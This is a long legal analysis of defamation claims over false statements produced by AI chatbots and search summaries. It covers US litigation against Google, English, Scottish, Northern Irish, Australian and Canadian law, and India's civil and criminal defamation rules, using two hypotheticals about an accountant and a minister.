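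Google argued that nobody could tell who had received the outputs. Starbuck replied that two people had asked him about the accusations. He also cited output from Google's own AI supposedly stating that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot whose unreliability was the basis of his case. Adams nevertheless accepted that the figure could be right. She also refused to disregard output supposedly stating that Google had deliberately engineered the chatbot to harm people like him.

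Both "admissions" are probably worthless as evidence. A chatbot normally can't see other users' conversations, and a model asked leading questions about a conspiracy will often make one up. Google's logs and internal messages could show what really happened. The main value of the ruling for Starbuck, who has seen only his own screenshots, is that he can now seek those records through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

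The disclaimers did not help Google because they were not yet in evidence. Starbuck had not mentioned them in his complaint, and Adams could not tell what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. *Walters* did not help either, because Judge Cason had ruled after discovery, with proof of what Riehl saw and knew, and Adams had no such record. She also noted that Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the accusation. Google can still use the disclaimers later.

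The letters to the legal department matter most for actual malice. Both came before all 22 outputs, so if they identified the same accusations, someone at Google may have known the accusations were false while the chatbot continued to produce them. Walters had no comparable evidence. Nobody attached the letters to the court papers, and Adams did not know what was in them, but she held that they could have covered all 22 statements and reached the people responsible for the outputs. Google objected that lawyers do not control what a model produces. Adams answered that managing such a product is a team effort and that she could not rule out that the legal department was part of the team.

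At trial, Starbuck will have to prove all of this by clear and convincing evidence. The two posts on X may be weaker evidence because they concerned Bard and different falsehoods, though Google later merged Bard into Gemini, its current chatbot.

Adams expressly took no position on whether an AI output can be defamatory, and Claims Journal (2026) likewise reports that she left the novel issues undecided. Google had assumed, only for the purposes of its motion, that an output can be defamatory, and both sides agreed on the same basis that Starbuck is a public figure. Google can still argue that its chatbot's words are not statements of fact.

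### Keene v. Google and Wolf River Electric

In the 1990s James Keene, who was serving a sentence for a drug conspiracy, agreed to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in prison and report to the FBI. He received a pardon in return, and his story later became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene says that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The model most likely confused Keene with Hall. Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

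On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago allowed the claims about the life sentence to continue. The statement that Keene had a drug trafficking conviction is no longer part of the case. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, a stricter test than Delaware's, but this ruling was also based only on the allegations.

The judge's treatment of *Walters*, which Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length, could matter well beyond this case. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen several signs that its answers were unreliable, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google, the judge wrote, "is seeking factual information, not AI work product". Google argued that users could check the linked page, but the judge thought that many would see no reason to and that a citation makes a summary look better supported.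 Google also relied on a notice that the summaries may include mistakes. No such notice appeared in test searches run by Keene's lawyer, so the judge left that dispute for later.

The distinction between a chatbot and a search page is persuasive for 2025, when many people were still getting used to seeing AI text above their search results. It may become less persuasive as readers learn what these AI summaries are. Awkwardly, it also means that developers may face more legal risk when they put the same model in a product that people trust.

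Keene's evidence about notice looks stronger than Starbuck's. He says he complained to Google three times between May and the summer of 2025, and that Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. An apology suggests that someone at the company accepted that the statement was false. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed an amended complaint on October 14. In it, he alleges that the claim about a life sentence appeared again in June 2026, almost a year after he last complained to Google, and that further summaries called him a gun dealer and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" as late as September.

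According to Bot Mutiny, Keene is a limited public figure and so has to prove actual malice. His best evidence is the repeated claim about a life sentence, but a company that tried to remove an error and failed is not necessarily reckless. The outcome may depend on what Google's staff did after they apologised. The gun-dealing claim is a different falsehood, which he had apparently not complained about. As for "kingpin", he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy, and American courts disregard exaggeration when the gist of a statement is true. His complaint asks for at least $2.5 million on its first page and what appears to be $250 million later on. Google had not responded by mid-October, and no later ruling is publicly known.

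Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the clearest evidence of financial loss. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts after a Google AI tool falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* puts the claim at more than $100 million and reports that a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts in January 2026. If those courts treat the company as a private claimant, it will need to prove only negligence, and unlike Walters, it can cite lost customers. No court is known to have found liability in this case either, but its facts fit the traditional requirements better than those of the other three.

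### How A and M would fare

A, the accountant with the invented fraud conviction, is a private person, so negligence would normally be enough. A could use court records to prove that the conviction doesn't exist, and if the user who was thinking of hiring A went elsewhere, A has suffered a measurable loss. A court might treat an answer to one user about one accountant as a private matter, like the credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet*. In some states A could then recover damages without proving a loss, because the law there presumes that a false accusation of crime is harmful.

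Negligence would still be hard to prove. A would need an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done and why it would have prevented this answer. That could cost far more than one lost client is worth, so suing might not make sense even if A had a good claim. A's case would be much stronger if A had complained to the developer first. If A sent an official record showing no convictions and the model repeated the accusation a month later, A could argue that the company knew the accusation was false and did nothing, which might satisfy even the test for public figures.

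M, the minister, would almost certainly lose. M has to prove that the bribe never happened, and nobody outside the affair knows whether it did. Even with such proof, M would need clear and convincing evidence that someone responsible for the model knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A complaint to the developer would help M much less than it would help A, because M has no record to send with it, only a denial. American courts do not treat a denial by itself as proof of actual malice, since guilty people deny accusations too.

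The developer would therefore probably not be liable for telling users that M took a bribe, even though the model presented an allegation as fact. *Sullivan* protects such errors for the sake of people who criticise the powerful and sometimes get things wrong. The answer is still inaccurate, and a developer that wanted its model to be truthful would have to train it to say that the accusation is unproven, although American law would rarely punish the omission.

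## How would the same answer fare in England, Australia and Canada?

M, the minister, would probably win in England. An English claimant does not have to prove that a statement is false or that anybody was careless, the two hardest parts of an American claim. But M would have to show that the statement did serious harm or is likely to, which could be difficult because a chatbot's answer may have reached only one person. Australia has a similar test, while most of Canada still lets courts presume harm.

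As of early December 2026, no English court is known to have ruled on a language model's output. Matthew Cleary, in *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims*, also found no English judgment and expects judges to rely on traditional principles. Both sides in such a case would therefore have to argue from a statute and from cases about newspapers, emails and tweets.

### Serious harm

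Section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013* sets out the serious harm test. A business that trades for profit must show serious financial loss. If A's accountancy firm were a company and sued in its own name, one lost client would probably not be enough.

Bruno Lachaux, a French aerospace engineer, sued over articles in three British newspapers that accused him, among other things, of violence towards his wife. The publishers argued that the articles had not done him serious harm. In *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant must prove that the words caused serious harm or are likely to, so their gravity is no longer enough by itself. Lord Sumption gave the example of a grave accusation that reaches very few people, or only people who do not believe it. A limited or disbelieving audience can now defeat the claim, rather than only reduce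 the damages.

Lachaux still won, though no readers gave evidence that they thought less of him. The trial judge inferred serious harm from the newspapers' readership figures, the gravity of the accusations, and the likelihood that people who knew Lachaux or would meet him later had read them. The Supreme Court agreed that future acquaintances could be counted. This helps A, because the user who was thinking of hiring A may have known nothing else about A.

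A private chat has no readership figures, so a claimant with one known reader needs to show what that reader thought. In *Sobrinho v Impresa Publishing* (2016), the High Court said that serious harm is not a "numbers game" and that a statement to one person can do very serious damage. An employer might withdraw a job offer, for example. But in *Bode v Mundell* (2016), a claim over an email sent to a few people failed because none of its readers believed the allegations. Fred Riehl, the journalist who received the false answer in *Walters*, did not believe it either.

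A claimant can also rely on harm that hasn't occurred when the claim begins. According to the Act's official explanatory notes, the word "likely" covers such harm. If the chatbot still gives the false answer about A, future clients may read it. A developer that corrects the answer quickly weakens this part of the claim, though it can't undo what earlier users read.

### Truth, opinion and public interest

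Once a claimant has proved serious harm, the developer needs a defence. For the defence of truth, in section 2 of the Act, it must show that the meaning of the statement is substantially true. *"Free software" activist wins libel claim*, by the law firm Simkins (2026), describes a case in which the High Court awarded £70,000 to Matthew Garrett, a software engineer. A couple who ran two websites had accused him of a campaign of online harassment, but had too little evidence for any of their defences. The developer of a model that invents a conviction is in a worse position, because no evidence exists. If the model has instead confused the claimant with someone who was convicted, that person's conviction doesn't make the accusation true of the claimant.

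Section 3 protects honest opinion. The statement must be an opinion and indicate its basis, and an honest person must have been able to hold that opinion based on facts that existed at the time or on certain legally protected reports. In *Blake v Fox*, one of the people who had called the actor Laurence Fox a racist on Twitter could not use this defence because her tweet did not indicate a basis for her opinion.

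"A has a conviction for fraud" is not an opinion, so section 3 does not apply. If the model instead says that A is untrustworthy because of the conviction, that is an opinion with a stated basis, but the conviction does not exist. A developer could use the defence only if the model drew a harsh conclusion from real facts, for instance by calling A careless after citing a genuine disciplinary finding. The UK Human Rights Blog objects that an AI system cannot prove that it honestly held an opinion. However, the Act requires the claimant to show that the defendant did not hold it, which should be easy if nobody at the company had heard of A.

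A newspaper that got a story about M wrong would normally rely on section 4, which requires it to show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that it reasonably believed publishing the statement was in the public interest. Bribery by a minister easily meets the first condition. The second is hard for a developer to meet, because nobody there knew the statement existed, so nobody could have believed that publishing it was in the public interest.

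The developer could argue that it held a more general belief, that the public benefits from a model that answers questions about ministers. This argument has some appeal, since a model that avoided every question about corruption would be much less useful to voters. But section 4 refers to "the statement complained of", and if believing in the value of the whole product were enough, the defence would cover every falsehood the model produced. Developers would also get more protection than newspapers, which have to justify each story.

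A complaint from M could improve the developer's position. If an employee studies the evidence in response, the developer can form a reasonable belief about what the model should tell people. Section 4 also requires courts to disregard a failure to verify an allegation when the statement is an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant. An answer that reports the accusation and M's denial might qualify, but "M took a bribe" would not, because it takes one side.

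### Can the developer deny being the publisher?

Section 5 gives website operators a defence if someone else posted the statement. Facebook could use it if a user posted a chatbot's false answer there, but might have to respond to a complaint if the claimant could not identify the user. When a company's chatbot shows the answer on the company's own website, no one else has posted it. Paul Tweed, a Belfast libel lawyer, argues that such text is new material and falls outside the protections technology companies have relied on. His reading fits the wording of section 5 well.

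Section 10 of the Defamation Act 2013 prevents a court from hearing a claim against anyone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, unless it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of those people instead. It takes its definitions of those three terms from section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, *Responsibility for publication*. An author is the person who originated the statement, unless they did not intend it to be published at all. An editor is responsible for the statement's content or for the decision to publish it, and a publisher is a business that issues material to the public. Someone who only operates a system that others use to retrieve or distribute a statement is none of these.

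A developer could argue that it only operates a system and never intended to publish this sentence. But the exception for unintended publication better fits a private diary, because a company that sells a chatbot intends people to read its answers. The developer also trains the model how to answer, which looks like responsibility for content. It is less clear whether a chat with one person is "material to the public", but a summary that Google shows above its search results probably is.

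Older cases about search engines help the developer somewhat. Cleary cites a 2009 decision that Google was not liable for defamatory words in its search results, even after a complaint, because its role was passive. A model resembles that search engine when it quotes a website, but not when it composes a new accusation.

Even if the developer were not an author, editor or publisher, section 10 would not protect it if there was nobody else to sue. Section 10 matters more when one company trains a model and another builds it into a product. The developer could then argue that A should sue the deployer, which chose to offer the model to users.

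The 1996 Act also offers a defence to someone outside all three definitions who took reasonable care and had no reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. This would bring something like the American negligence test into English law, but with the burden of proof on the developer. The defence would be hard to keep after a clear complaint with evidence.

### One accusation in many versions

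Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about A in a year. Three hundred read that A "has a conviction for fraud", 200 read that A "was convicted of fraud in 2019", and the other 500 read about thefts, forged invoices and tax offences. Some of the 1,000 don't believe what they read, and most never meet A. It is unclear whether A can add up the harm from all these answers.

In English law, each communication to a reader is a separate publication. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Banks v Cadwalladr* (2023), as Wilson, Campbell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defamation Act 2013*. A newspaper article read by 100,000 people is therefore published 100,000 times, although every reader sees the same words.

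The problem of different words arose in *Amersi v Leslie* (2023). Mohamed Amersi, a businessman, sued Charlotte Leslie, a former MP, and her organisation over 16 memos about him sent to people connected with the Conservative Party. Mr Justice Nicklin ruled that each publication had to cause serious harm by itself and dismissed the claim. On that view, A would have to find individual readers whose opinion mattered enough for a single answer to cause serious harm, however many people had read the accusation.

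The Court of Appeal refused to let Amersi appeal, but Lord Justice Warby doubted part of Nicklin's reasoning. He thought a claimant could arguably combine the harm from many publications of an identical statement, and might be able to do so if the differences were minimal and did not affect the meaning. He rejected combining different statements merely because they made the same allegation. The Act's test applies to a "statement", which it defines as words, pictures or other ways of conveying meaning, rather than the meaning itself. Parliament used the wider word "imputation" elsewhere in the Act, including section 9, which deals with defendants based abroad.

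Warby's approach would probably let A combine the 300 identical answers. A could argue for adding the 200 that mention 2019 because the date hardly affects the accusation, but a court might disagree. The court would have to consider the 500 answers about other crimes separately. Because Warby did not need to decide whether answers can be combined, a judge might still follow Nicklin.

This rule makes sense for memos, which people write separately, but it works much less well for a language model, which rarely produces exactly the same words twice. A developer whose model falsely accused A of a different crime each time would face less risk than one whose model always repeated the same accusation, even if both models misled the same number of people. Courts could reduce this problem by treating small differences in wording as immaterial, but that would not help when one answer alleges theft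 and another alleges fraud, because those are different accusations.

Time limits are another difficulty for A, since a claimant usually has one year to sue. Under section 8 of the Act, if someone publishes a statement to the public and later repeats substantially the same statement, the year runs from the first publication. If A argues that all the answers are substantially the same, the developer may reply that the first one appeared two years ago, so the claim is too late. A could respond that a private chat is not publication to the public, so each chat has its own time limit, but this argument is weaker for AI summaries in a search engine.

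### Finding out who read it

The best evidence comes from a reader who believed the answer and acted on it, but such readers are hard to find. Warby observes that people seldom want to get involved, and that those who now think badly of the claimant are the least willing to help. The developer may find such readers more easily, since it has users' account details. In Amersi's case, the defendants took the very unusual step of producing statements from five of the six recipients the court was considering.

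A can also test the chatbot to estimate how many people read the accusation. Suppose A's solicitor asks neutral questions about A in 200 new conversations, and 60 of the answers mention the fraud conviction. If the company's records show that 500 other people asked similar questions, about 150 of them probably read the accusation, with a reasonable range of about 120 to 180. This assumes that the model has not changed and that the users worded their questions in much the same way. A should run the tests before complaining, because the developer may correct the answer within days.

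The number of people who asked is harder to get because only the company has it. A would need a court to order disclosure, but when Amersi sought documents about recipients he could not name, the judge put that part of his claim on hold as unnecessary and disproportionate. Asking for anonymous totals and the wording of the answers would be easier to defend than asking for users' names.

The date of the complaint may also affect the count. In *Banks*, a talk by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr stayed online after she had lost her public interest defence, and the claimant had to prove serious harm from that later period alone. If a developer had the 1996 defence until A complained, only the answers it gave after the complaint would count.

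Readers may also repeat the accusation to others. Nicklin held that this further damage could not make a claim succeed if the original publication had not caused serious harm to the claimant's reputation with the first reader. Warby thought the opposite view was arguable. Claimants who spread the accusation themselves, for example by posting screenshots, can make it harder to show that the defendant caused the damage. Amersi had this problem in his claim against Leslie because he had circulated some of the memos.

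### A and M in an English court

A has a better claim in England than in the United States. A has no fraud conviction, so the developer cannot prove the answer true, and A does not need an expert to explain how a careful company would have trained the model. If the user believed the answer and hired someone else, a court could find serious harm from that one reader, because a false accusation of fraud is among the most damaging things one can say about an accountant. If the user checked the professional register and hired A anyway, the claim would probably fail unless A could show that others had read the answer. In either case, a trial may cost more than any likely damages.

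M's case depends mostly on the burden of proof. Nobody outside the affair knows whether M took the bribe, so the developer can't prove that M did. The public interest defence probably fails for the reasons above. If the chatbot has given many people much the same answer about M, a court could infer serious harm. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Blake v Fox*. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, it held that the mass publication of each tweet pointed only to serious harm.

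Under English law, the developer could not argue that newspapers had already ruined M's reputation. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Lachaux* that damage from earlier publications of the same accusation is legally irrelevant to the damage from this one. It also doesn't help the developer that M's political opponents are the people most likely to ask. Wilson and colleagues report that the court in *Banks* treated an audience's generally low opinion of the claimant as irrelevant to serious harm.

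One objection to this result is that M may be guilty. A minister who hid a bribe well would win on the same evidence as an innocent one, and the public would lose a true answer because nobody could prove it. The American rule has the opposite fault, since an innocent minister may be unable to clear their name. In both countries, a model is more accurate if it calls the accusation unproven. In England, however, even an attributed accusation can be risky, because the law generally treats repeating a libel as equivalent to making it.

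### Northern Ireland, Scotland and a planned group action

A would have an easier claim in Northern Ireland. The Northern Ireland Assembly passed its own defamation law in 2022 without the serious harm test. Courts there still presume that a libel did damage, though they can stop trivial claims. Scotland requires serious harm. It also bars claims against anyone who is not an author, editor or publisher, even when there is nobody else to sue, so a developer that did not meet those definitions would be safer there than in England.

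Tweed may therefore have good reason to choose carefully where to sue. Legal IT Insider's *High profile libel lawyer prepares group action against tech giants* names OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon among his targets. In *Paul Tweed building case against tech companies over defamatory AI chatbots*, he told Irish Legal News that a broad range of clients had consulted him about AI chatbots. No court filing is publicly known. A group action would let claimants share the cost of finding out how the models work, but in England each would still have to prove serious harm to their own reputation.

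### Australia

Most Australian states and territories adopted a serious harm requirement in July 2021. An English court usually decides at trial whether the harm was serious, but an Australian judge can decide this before trial and normally should if a party asks. An early decision saves money when the only person who read the accusation doubted it. It could also end a stronger claim before the claimant has obtained the company's records of who else read the accusation. Before suing, a claimant must send the publisher a concerns notice that identifies the serious harm, then give it time to offer a correction.

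Under Australian law, someone can be the publisher of words without knowing what they were. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), the High Court held that media companies had published comments that the public left on their Facebook pages. The companies had encouraged people to comment, and it did not matter that they had not intended to publish anything defamatory. A developer that invites questions and supplies the answers itself seems to play an even larger part in publication.

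Legislators responded to cases like this with new protections for online intermediaries. New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory brought them into force in July 2024, Victoria followed that September, and the rest of the country has moved more slowly. An online service now has a defence if it offers an accessible way to complain and takes reasonable steps to block the material within seven days of a valid complaint. The author, originator or poster of the material cannot use the defence. A forum that hosts someone's copy of a chatbot's answer can use it, but the chatbot's developer will struggle to show that someone else originated the words.

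Search engines have a separate exemption for automated results that identify a web page by details such as its title, a link or an extract. That describes a traditional Google result, but it does not fit an AI summary that joins facts from several pages in new sentences very well, and it fits a summary that invents a conviction even less. No Australian court is known to have decided either point. Brian Hood, the mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as a convicted criminal, sent his concerns notice before these intermediary reforms existed, but the reforms would probably not have protected OpenAI.

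### Canada

Canada's common law is more favourable to claimants. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), a claimant must prove that the words were defamatory, referred to the claimant and reached at least one other person. Courts then presume that the words were false and caused damage, and the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The defendant can still defend itself by proving that the words were true or that it communicated responsibly on a matter of public interest. Quebec has its own civil law, which requires fault.

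The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had unusually good evidence that someone believed an AI's false accusation. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted him with a Google AI summary and cancelled one of his concerts. According to his lawsuit, the summary falsely stated that he was on the national sex offender registry and had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet. The First Nation later apologised publicly. Even in England, the cancelled concert would have been strong evidence that the summary caused serious harm, however few people read it.

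MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He alleged that the summary came from a defective design and that Google should have known it could produce false statements. A claimant in an ordinary Canadian libel case does not have to prove carelessness, but the allegation might have helped MacIsaac answer an argument that Google never chose the words. Google might also have tried to use an Ontario law that lets courts dismiss some claims about speech on matters of public interest at an early stage. To avoid dismissal, a claimant has to show, among other things, that the harm is serious enough to outweigh the value of protecting the speech. It is hard to see much value in protecting an invented criminal record.

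MacIsaac ended the lawsuit on July 29, before a judge had decided any of this, and the notice he filed gave no reason. Neither he nor Google answered reporters' questions, so it is not publicly known whether they settled.

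## What do India's civil and criminal rules add?

A, the accountant with the invented fraud conviction, could sue the developer for damages in India and also ask a magistrate to put someone on trial for defamation. Both cases can run at the same time. No Indian court appears to have ruled on whether a language model's answer can be criminal defamation, or on who would be guilty of it. The offence dates from 1860, and Parliament re-enacted it almost unchanged in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The new text still covers printing and engraving but does not mention computers.

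### The offence

Since July 2024 the offence of defamation has been in section 356 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code. According to the text on India Code, the government's database of legislation, the section applies to anyone who makes or publishes an "imputation" about a person, meaning a damaging claim. The accused must have intended to harm the person's reputation, or known or had reason to believe that the claim would do so. The claim must also lower other people's opinion of the person, for instance of their character, creditworthiness or fitness for their profession, as a claim that an accountant was convicted of fraud plainly would.

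The definition in section 356 does not require the claim to be false. The required state of mind concerns harm, unlike the American test of actual malice, which concerns what the speaker thought about the truth. Someone who sincerely believes an accusation can therefore still meet the requirement by knowing that it will harm the person accused. The complainant need not show that any harm followed, as the Law Commission of India's *The Law on Criminal Defamation* (2024) explains, drawing on earlier Supreme Court decisions.

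In one of the section's illustrations, a man points to Z when asked who stole B's watch. A chatbot that names a culprit when asked does much the same. In another, a speaker says that Z is honest and never stole the watch, hoping that listeners will suspect Z. A model that says, unprompted, that it has found no evidence of fraud by A could leave a similar impression, although the speaker in the illustration means to create it.

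The section also protects companies and, unlike English or American law, it protects the dead. A model's false answer about a dead person can be an offence if somebody intended it to hurt the family's feelings, but that intent would be very hard to prove against a developer.

Criminal defamation carries up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The new code added community service as a possible sentence, which Chambers' *Litigation 2025* (2025) lists for only six offences.

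Under LatestLaws' *BNSS Section 222*, normally only a person injured by the statement can start a criminal case. The police cannot investigate on their own, the accused has a right to bail, and the two sides can settle without the court's permission. A magistrate decides whether to summon the accused. Martin Bernklau's complaint about Copilot stopped with the German prosecutors, but an Indian complainant could ask a magistrate directly whether there can be a crime without a human author.

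### When truth is not enough

The first of Section 356's ten exceptions excuses a true statement only if making or publishing it was for the public good. The accused has to prove both the truth and the public good, as the Supreme Court held in *Chaman Lal v. State of Punjab* (1970).

Suppose A really was convicted of a small theft at 19, and the model reported it accurately 30 years later. In the United States, a libel claim would fail because the answer was true. An Indian court would also have to decide whether telling this user served the public good, which the section treats as a question of fact. The court might find that it did if A were an accountant and the user a client, but not if A were a gardener and the user a neighbour. A model trained only to be accurate would therefore still create some legal risk in India, because an accurate answer may not serve the public good.

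Most of the other exceptions require good faith. They cover opinions about a public servant's official conduct, complaints to someone in authority, and warnings meant to protect the listener. The ninth exception covers accusations that people make to protect their own interests, someone else's or the public's. The example in the law is a shopkeeper who tells his manager not to give Z credit because he has a low opinion of Z's honesty.

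Good faith requires more than sincerity. In *Harbhajan Singh v. State of Punjab*, the Supreme Court held that a person relying on the ninth exception does not have to prove the accusation true, but must show that they took due care and had a rational basis for believing it. Courts consider, among other things, whether the accused made any enquiry first. The accused has to prove good faith only on the balance of probabilities, but a developer whose model makes an accusation has no enquiry to describe.

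### Attempts to end the offence

In 2014 the politician Subramanian Swamy accused J. Jayalalithaa, then chief minister of Tamil Nadu, of corruption, and the state government filed defamation cases against him. Swamy challenged the law that makes defamation a crime. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Judgment in Plain English*, other prominent politicians joined him, including Rahul Gandhi and Arvind Kejriwal.

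In *Subramanian Swamy v. Union of India* (2016), two judges of the Supreme Court of India upheld the offence of criminal defamation, holding that it was not an unreasonable restriction on free speech. India's constitution lists defamation among the grounds on which Parliament may restrict speech, and the court treated reputation as a constitutional right too. According to the American Society of International Law's summary, the judges considered criminal penalties an appropriate way to balance the two rights.

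The Law Commission of India, which advises the government on law reform, also recommended keeping the offence. It argued that a crime injures society as well as its victim, and that no payment restores a lost reputation. The second argument is an odd reason to keep a criminal penalty, since a prison sentence doesn't restore a reputation either. The commission acknowledged the concern that people may keep quiet for fear of prosecution, and that the powerful may use the law to suppress reasonable criticism.

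A case against The Wire, a news website, shows how long such a prosecution can last. In 2016 The Wire published an article about a dossier on Jawaharlal Nehru University, and a professor there, Amita Singh, filed a criminal complaint. When the case reached the Supreme Court in September 2025, Justice M. M. Sundresh remarked, "I think time has come to decriminalise all this." The Leaflet's *‘The time has come to decriminalise defamation law’, mulls Justice Sundresh* reports that he doubted whether making defamation between private individuals a crime served any public purpose. The court paused the trial, according to Greater Kashmir's *Time has come to decriminalise defamation* (2025).

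His remark was not a ruling, and two judges cannot overrule an earlier decision by two others. A year later the case was still undecided. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court disposes of plea for early hearing* (2026) reports that on September 9 a bench of three judges dealt with a request for an early hearing and left the parties free to ask for an end to the pause. The Wire wants the court to cancel its summons, which the judges could do without reconsidering the 2016 decision. The offence therefore remains in force, and the article's publisher still does not know, ten years after it appeared, whether it will face trial.

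### Who could a court try?

A model is not a person and can't commit a crime, so a complainant would have to accuse the company, someone who works there, or the user.

An Indian court can convict a company of an offence that requires a guilty mind. In *Iridium v. Motorola* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the intentions of the people who control a company can count as the company's own. A court can fine a company but can't imprison it. The complainant would still have to find somebody whose state of mind fits section 356, and the people in charge usually won't have heard of A until someone complains.

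A complainant could argue that the developer had "reason to believe" harm would follow, because its own tests showed that the model sometimes invented convictions. But the section refers to a belief that "such imputation" will do harm, which suggests a particular claim about a particular person, so knowing the general error rate is probably not enough, as with actual malice.

A complaint from A removes much of this difficulty. Once somebody responsible at the company has read the accusation, the company knows that its model produces it and that it will harm A. If the model repeats the accusation a month later, the remaining dispute is whether the company "makes or publishes" a sentence that its software generated. Its lawyers could argue that the company genuinely tried to fix the error and failed, but that is a better answer to a charge of intending harm than to one of knowing that harm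 would follow.

*Google India v. Visaka Industries* (2019) suggests that this risk is real. A building materials company accused Google's Indian subsidiary of criminal defamation for allegedly failing to remove another person's posts after a complaint. The Supreme Court let the case continue, applying an older version of India's safe harbour, but did not decide whether Google was guilty. Because Google had not written the posts, its position may have been easier to defend than that of a company whose language model generates a defamatory statement.

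Employees and directors are harder to convict. Under *Sunil Bharti Mittal v. CBI* (2015), directors are not guilty merely because their company is. Either a statute must make them responsible, which section 356 does not, or there must be evidence that they took an active part with criminal intent. The strongest case would be against a manager who read the letter, could have stopped the answer and decided not to.

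Living abroad may not protect that manager. Chambers notes that section 48 of the new code punishes people outside India who abet an offence inside it. But abetting requires instigation, conspiracy or intentional help, so an executive who only approved a product for the Indian market has probably not abetted an offence.

Users are at greater risk than they may realise. Someone who copies the false answer about A into a neighbourhood chat group has read it and chosen to publish it, and almost certainly knows it will damage an accountant's reputation. Believing the chatbot is no defence to this part of the offence. The user would need one of the good-faith exceptions, and the outcome could depend on who received the claim and whether the user checked it. Someone who warns a business partner before the partner hires A is close to the shopkeeper in the illustration, unlike someone who posts the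 accusation to 500 strangers. In either case, a court would ask why the user did not check the conviction. A user who tells a model to write a false story about A and then posts it has the weakest position, because that user supplies the intention as well as the audience.

### The civil claim

Judges have developed India's civil law of defamation largely from English cases, and no statute sets it out. As in England, the defendant has to prove that the statement is true, but that proof is a complete defence even if publishing the statement benefited nobody. A civil claim over an accurate answer about A's old theft could therefore fail, while giving the answer could still be a criminal offence.

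India has not adopted England's serious harm test. The Law Commission of India says a person can sue over written defamation without proving actual damage, and several Indian courts have said the same about spoken words. One reader may therefore be enough to support a claim, though the damages might be small. In many Indian states, the court fee for a civil suit rises with the sum claimed, so a criminal complaint can be a cheaper way to put pressure on a company.

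Civil defamation claims are much harder for public officials to win. In *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994), the Supreme Court held that officials cannot recover damages for false statements about their official conduct unless the publisher showed reckless disregard for the truth. A journalist who made reasonable checks has a defence even if the story was wrong. The Court drew on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, but its rule applies to damages, not prosecutions. A minister who would lose a civil case because the publisher wasn't reckless can still seek a prosecution under section 356, where the accused has to prove truth or good faith.

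### Orders to remove text before trial

An Indian civil case can take many years, so claimants often care most about the interim injunction, a court order that removes the statement until the trial. In 2024 the television company Zee obtained one against Bloomberg over an article about a regulator's investigation of Zee's accounts. The Supreme Court set the order aside in *Bloomberg v. Zee* (2024). It held that courts should restrain publication before trial only in exceptional cases, and that an order made without hearing the publisher requires material that is "malicious" or "palpably false". The judges worried that such an order can end a debate before anyone has examined the evidence.

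Indian courts have followed an English decision from 1891, and they now have to apply its test to AI-generated material. Raghav Chadha, a member of India's upper house of parliament, changed parties in 2026 and then sued unnamed people over altered images and videos of him, many of them made with AI. He asked the court to have the material removed and to ban similar content. At the hearing he dropped his claim about the use of his face and voice and relied only on defamation.

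On July 1 Justice Subramonium Prasad of the Delhi High Court ordered the platforms to remove six of the 52 items within two weeks and to give Chadha information that could identify the people who had posted them. According to RawLaw's *Delhi High Court Declines to Ban AI-Generated Political Criticism of Raghav Chadha*, most of the others were satire about Chadha's change of party, his alliances and his policies, and the judge left them online. SCC Online's *Public Figures Must Tolerate Political Satire, But Not Vulgar AI Deepfakes* reports his view that politicians must accept satire as part of their profession. He also observed that people now use AI to express political opinions, so courts have to consider each item separately until Parliament legislates.

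The judge removed the six items because they were profane and vulgar. That is hard to reconcile with *Bloomberg v. Zee*, because a vulgar picture may make no factual claim that could be palpably false. The distinction between vulgar and other items also gives little guidance on chatbots, whose false accusations tend to be polite. But court records can contradict a polite accusation such as "A has a conviction for fraud", so A might satisfy the Supreme Court's test more easily than Chadha did for most of his 52 items.

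The Supreme Court has also protected accurate text from removal. A lower court had ordered the Wikimedia Foundation to take down a Wikipedia page about a defamation suit by the news agency ANI, which has separately sued OpenAI. JURIST's *India Supreme Court reverses takedown order against Wikimedia on free speech grounds* reports that the Supreme Court found the order disproportionate. A model should therefore be able to tell users in India that somebody has sued for defamation, as long as it describes the case accurately.

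### Does Section 79 cover text that a model composes?

India's safe harbour, section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000, protects intermediaries such as social networks and internet providers from civil and criminal liability for "third party information" that they carry or host. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an intermediary must remove unlawful material when a court or the government tells it to, but not because of a private complaint alone. If section 79 covers a developer, the developer could therefore wait for an order after receiving A's letter.

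Like Section 230 in the United States, Section 79 seems not to cover an accusation that the model invents, because no third party supplied it. Section 79 also normally requires that the intermediary not "select or modify" the information it transmits, but a model selects every word of the sentences it writes.

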